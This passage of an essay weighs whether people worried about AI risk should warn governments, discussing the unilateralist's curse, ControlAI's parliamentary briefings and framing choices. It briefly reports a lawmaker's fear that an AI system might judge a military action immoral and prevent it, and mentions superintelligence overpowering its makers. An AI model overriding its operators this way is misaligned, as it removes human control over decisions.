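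Companies also answer to a government that can order them all to stop, but nobody can give that order to the United States and China. A government that falls behind could attack its rival's data centres, whereas a company may go bankrupt. A race between governments would not necessarily replace the one between companies. If Washington paid several laboratories to work faster without merging them, they would keep competing, using public money.

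Companies coordinated somewhat better in 2026 than Tomasik expected. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But a government had to bring six companies together for the White House accord, which supports part of his argument.

### The unilateralist's curse

Tomasik could not have kept the subject quiet on his own, because whoever was most optimistic about publishing could still have published. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and compares it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

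Suppose an essay about military AI would do harm, and its true value is −1 on some scale. Each researcher's estimate of that value has a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher thinks the essay would do good if her error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If *N* researchers could publish it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^*N*.

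| Researchers who could publish | Chance that someone publishes the harmful essay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish, and the researchers' estimates are right on average. But the example assumes that they make their mistakes independently. People who worry about AI often read the same authors and go to the same conferences, so they may all be wrong together. If so, the number of people who could speak matters less, but their agreement is also less reassuring.

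Someone deciding alone can allow for the curse by publishing only if she expects a larger benefit than she would otherwise require. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much larger, assuming that the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as people's errors do. With four people, each should act only if her estimate is above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance that the harmful essay appears from 50% to 9%. An essay with a true value of +1 would still appear 94% of the time, because only one of the four estimates has to be above 1.

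She could also ask how a majority of the people able to publish would vote, and do what they would choose. Bostrom and colleagues call their general rule the principle of conformity. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until a conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Tomasik's two private conversations were a much smaller form of consultation. But consulting people about a dangerous idea requires telling them about it.

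The curse also works in reverse when one person can block an action. Suppose an institute issues a warning only if all ten of its researchers agree, and the warning's true value is +1. With the same errors as before, the chance that at least one of them wrongly objects is 82%. An organisation that requires unanimity will therefore warn too rarely.

Historical examples don't clearly support conformity. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, though the calculation by Frisch and Peierls probably mattered more. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Daniel Ellsberg also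 acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, but many people now admire him for it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether the world would have done better if everyone had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actions that went well more easily than the ones that went badly, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, not everyone who acts independently, as it is commonly misread to mean, and that those who adjust for it can still act alone.

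### Once the idea is public

In the example, a twentieth researcher can keep the idea secret by staying silent only if the other nineteen do too, which happens about 4% of the time. In those cases, all nineteen thought publishing would do harm, so she should take their view seriously.

By 2026 the idea that AI could be dangerous was widely known. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes an April roundtable where members of a congressional subcommittee shared their fears about AI, some of them existential. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These politicians would learn nothing new from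 another essay making the same point.

But they did not all fear the same thing. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might judge a lethal military action immoral and prevent American forces from taking it. He and a campaigner could both ask for more control over AI and mean opposite things. The post *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that policymakers now pay attention to AI but worry about the wrong risks. Its author, who heads a think tank that tries to inform policymakers, admits to having a stake in this conclusion.

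Campaigners in 2026 therefore had to choose what to emphasise and whom to tell, and their choice could still do harm. For example, a speech about military dominance could make an official who was vaguely uneasy about AI want to get it first.

### Ways to warn

| What the speaker does | What an official learns about AI's power | About its danger | About rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses military advantage | It could decide wars | The main danger is losing | They may get it first |
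| Stresses loss of control | It could overpower its makers | It threatens whoever builds it | They face the same danger |
| Adds a proposal that inspectors can check | Whatever the warning says | Governments can do something about it | They might keep to an agreement |
| Urges cooperation on other grounds | Nothing | Nothing | They are worth working with |
| Corrects a false claim about a rival | Nothing new | Nothing new | They are further behind, or less interested, than it seemed |

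A warning about loss of control still draws officials' attention to how powerful AI is, so it could still backfire. But it also gives them a reason not to want that power. For example, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) that superintelligence could kill everyone and that the United States, China and other countries should join together to stop it.

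The best record of how politicians respond to such warnings comes from Britain. In late 2024 the campaign group ControlAI began briefing members of the UK's parliaments. It asked them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. Some staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything that mentioned "extinction". García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she and her colleagues met signed it. By May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. With ControlAI's help, one supporter, Alex Sobel MP, had also drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an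 emergency.

These politicians asked for restraint, not for Britain to build superintelligence. But a signature doesn't show everything a politician concluded from a briefing, and ControlAI did not test a different message on a comparison group. The figures come from ControlAI and from assessors who belong to a community that works with it. Britain is unlikely to build superintelligence before the United States or China, so its politicians have less reason to race than a Pentagon official, who might respond differently to the same briefing.

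American research suggests that campaigners don't need to invoke a foreign rival to get lawmakers' attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested different messages about AI on US state legislators. Compared with basic information about the organisation that contacted them, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar, so the results don't show which policies they preferred. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When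 “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can also reduce state legislators' support for childcare policy.

ControlAI got most of its signatures through private briefings. Its British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures directly to those emails. In a private meeting, a politician who thinks superintelligence would be safe in friendly hands can say so and hear the reply. Briefings may also influence people who weren't there. The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment in which he briefed about 75 legislators in a southern American state. After discussing it with him, the Niskanen Center concluded that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. A private briefing is also less likely than a speech to alarm a foreign government. But outsiders can't correct what officials hear in private,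 such as Sam Altman's reported claim about a Chinese AGI project.

Warnings seem to work better with a proposal. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a parliamentarian stopped her halfway through one briefing to ask what they could do, and that she has tried to bring up next steps earlier ever since. Having a proposal may matter more in Washington, where a frightened official with no other plan can easily find people who want to build AI faster. In its American briefings, ControlAI combines the warning about extinction with a call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

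A proposal to restrict AI reduces the temptation to race only if officials expect rivals to comply, so it matters whether inspectors can verify compliance. A campaigner who demands a ban that nobody knows how to verify may leave an official convinced both that AI is dangerous and that China would cheat. Rules about very large data centres would achieve less than a complete ban, but they would be easier to verify because inspectors could find the buildings.

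Tomasik's fallback was to promote cooperation between countries without mentioning AI. He suggests stronger international institutions, more trade and less nationalism, and argues that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won the race, it would be pointless. This approach draws almost no attention to AI, but it is slow, and many people already work for world peace. Campaigners who hide their real reason may also lose officials' trust if they are found out. One compromise might be to seek agreements like the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024 that people should control nuclear launches, which a government can support without believing in superintelligence.

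Correcting false claims about a rival could reduce the pressure to race, and it usually gives officials no new information about AI's power. If American officials believe China has a secret programme to build AGI, an analyst can point out that there is little evidence for one. But the correction has to be accurate. If she insists Chinese companies are far behind and one of them then releases a model as good as any in America, officials will trust her less about everything else, including the dangers of AI. If a rival is close, an honest analyst has to say so, even though this may encourage a race.

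### What silence costs

If campaigners kept quiet, officials would hear about AI mainly from people who sell it. lgonza counted at least 530 documented meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the technology department's meetings on AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. The comparison with ControlAI is not entirely fair, since ministers are supposed to meet companies and ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. But García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, and several said that technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits. Politicians who have heard only about the benefits have no obvious reason to slow down when they are told that China is catching up.

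Silence can also attract attention, as it did when Flyorov noticed that physicists had stopped publishing about uranium. If people who have warned about superintelligence for more than a decade stopped now, someone would almost certainly ask why. In some formal models, competitors take fewer risks when they know less about each other, but this supports keeping test results secret rather than staying silent about danger.

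People who soften their message may also lose trust. García Martínez advises against changing it to suit different parties, because politicians will notice the inconsistency. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and take the danger less seriously. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that plain speech was working with politicians by the summer of 2025. Both writers had already recommended plain speech, so they are not neutral judges of its results. They also report that officials in Washington who agree with them lack the power to act. Those officials would need support from colleagues and voters, who can't offer it if they haven't heard the argument.

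Silence would leave the public with the least say. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Voters are much less likely to press for such a rule if the people who know most about the danger choose not to mention it. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether a vote on a risky action should include everyone it would affect, not just the people able to carry it out. By that standard, a few experts who agree to keep quiet about superintelligence for the public's good are also deciding for people they haven't asked.
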